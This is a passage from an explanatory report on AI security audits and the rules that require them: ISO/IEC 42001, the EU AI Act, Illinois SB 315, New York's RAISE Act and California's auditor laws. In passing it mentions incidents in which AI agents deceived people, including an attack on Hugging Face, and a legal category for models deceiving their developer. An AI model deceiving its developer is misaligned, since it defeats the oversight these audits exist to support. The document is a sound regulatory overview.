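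The agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it would take an audit of the pipeline to show whether OpenAI would catch the next attack sooner.

### What standards and laws require

As of December 2026, none of the AI rules below requires an ordinary company to have an email assistant audited. Most apply to developers of large models.

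| Rule | Whom it binds | Relevant duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that adopt it or accept it in a contract | Risk assessment, internal audits and management reviews | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Adversarial testing, cybersecurity and incident reports | In application |
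| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses, and the organisations that use them | Cybersecurity, logging, monitoring and incident reports | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model developers; the audit duty covers only large ones | Incident reports and a yearly outside audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large model developers | Published safety practices and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
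| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Standards for those on a state register | Signed |

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard behind Microsoft's certificate, requires an organisation to run internal audits at planned intervals and choose auditors who can be impartial. A customer who receives a supplier's certificate should still ask for the test results.

Article 55 contains one of the EU AI Act's two sets of security duties. It applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. They must carry out and document adversarial testing, protect the model against attack and report serious incidents. These duties don't pass to a company that only rents such a model.

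The second set covers high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by use. Article 15 requires them to resist attacks such as poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must report serious incidents, and organisations that use the systems must monitor them and keep their logs for at least six months. An assistant that only handles mail is unlikely to qualify, but the unlisted script that summarises job applications might, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

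Illinois has the strictest audit requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a critical public report may deter these companies more than the fine.

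The auditor mainly checks compliance with the Act's transparency rules and with a safety framework the developer writes itself. The Act lists the subjects the framework must cover but sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with modest standards could pass.

The Act also gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once they have good reason to believe one has happened. The definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A stolen mailbox wouldn't count, and even the attack on Hugging Face might not have counted, because nobody was hurt and lawyers could argue over whether the agents' deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

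New York's amended RAISE Act uses similar definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither it nor SB 53, California's existing law on large developers, requires yearly outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date New York's law takes effect.

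California has started by regulating the auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A companion law, SB 813, creates a process for writing standards for their assessments. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), a July analysis written before the bill's text was final, says that the state did not yet require independent AI audits. Under that version of the bill, a company wouldn't be liable just for failing to meet one of the new standards. The register could still help the company with the email assistant find an outside assessor.

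Ordinary law imposes stricter duties on the company than any of these rules. For example, if the assistant sends personal data from the EU to a stranger, data-protection law usually gives the company 72 hours after discovering the breach to tell the regulator. The company can also add duties by contract, such as requiring its model supplier to announce updates in advance and hand over any published audit report.
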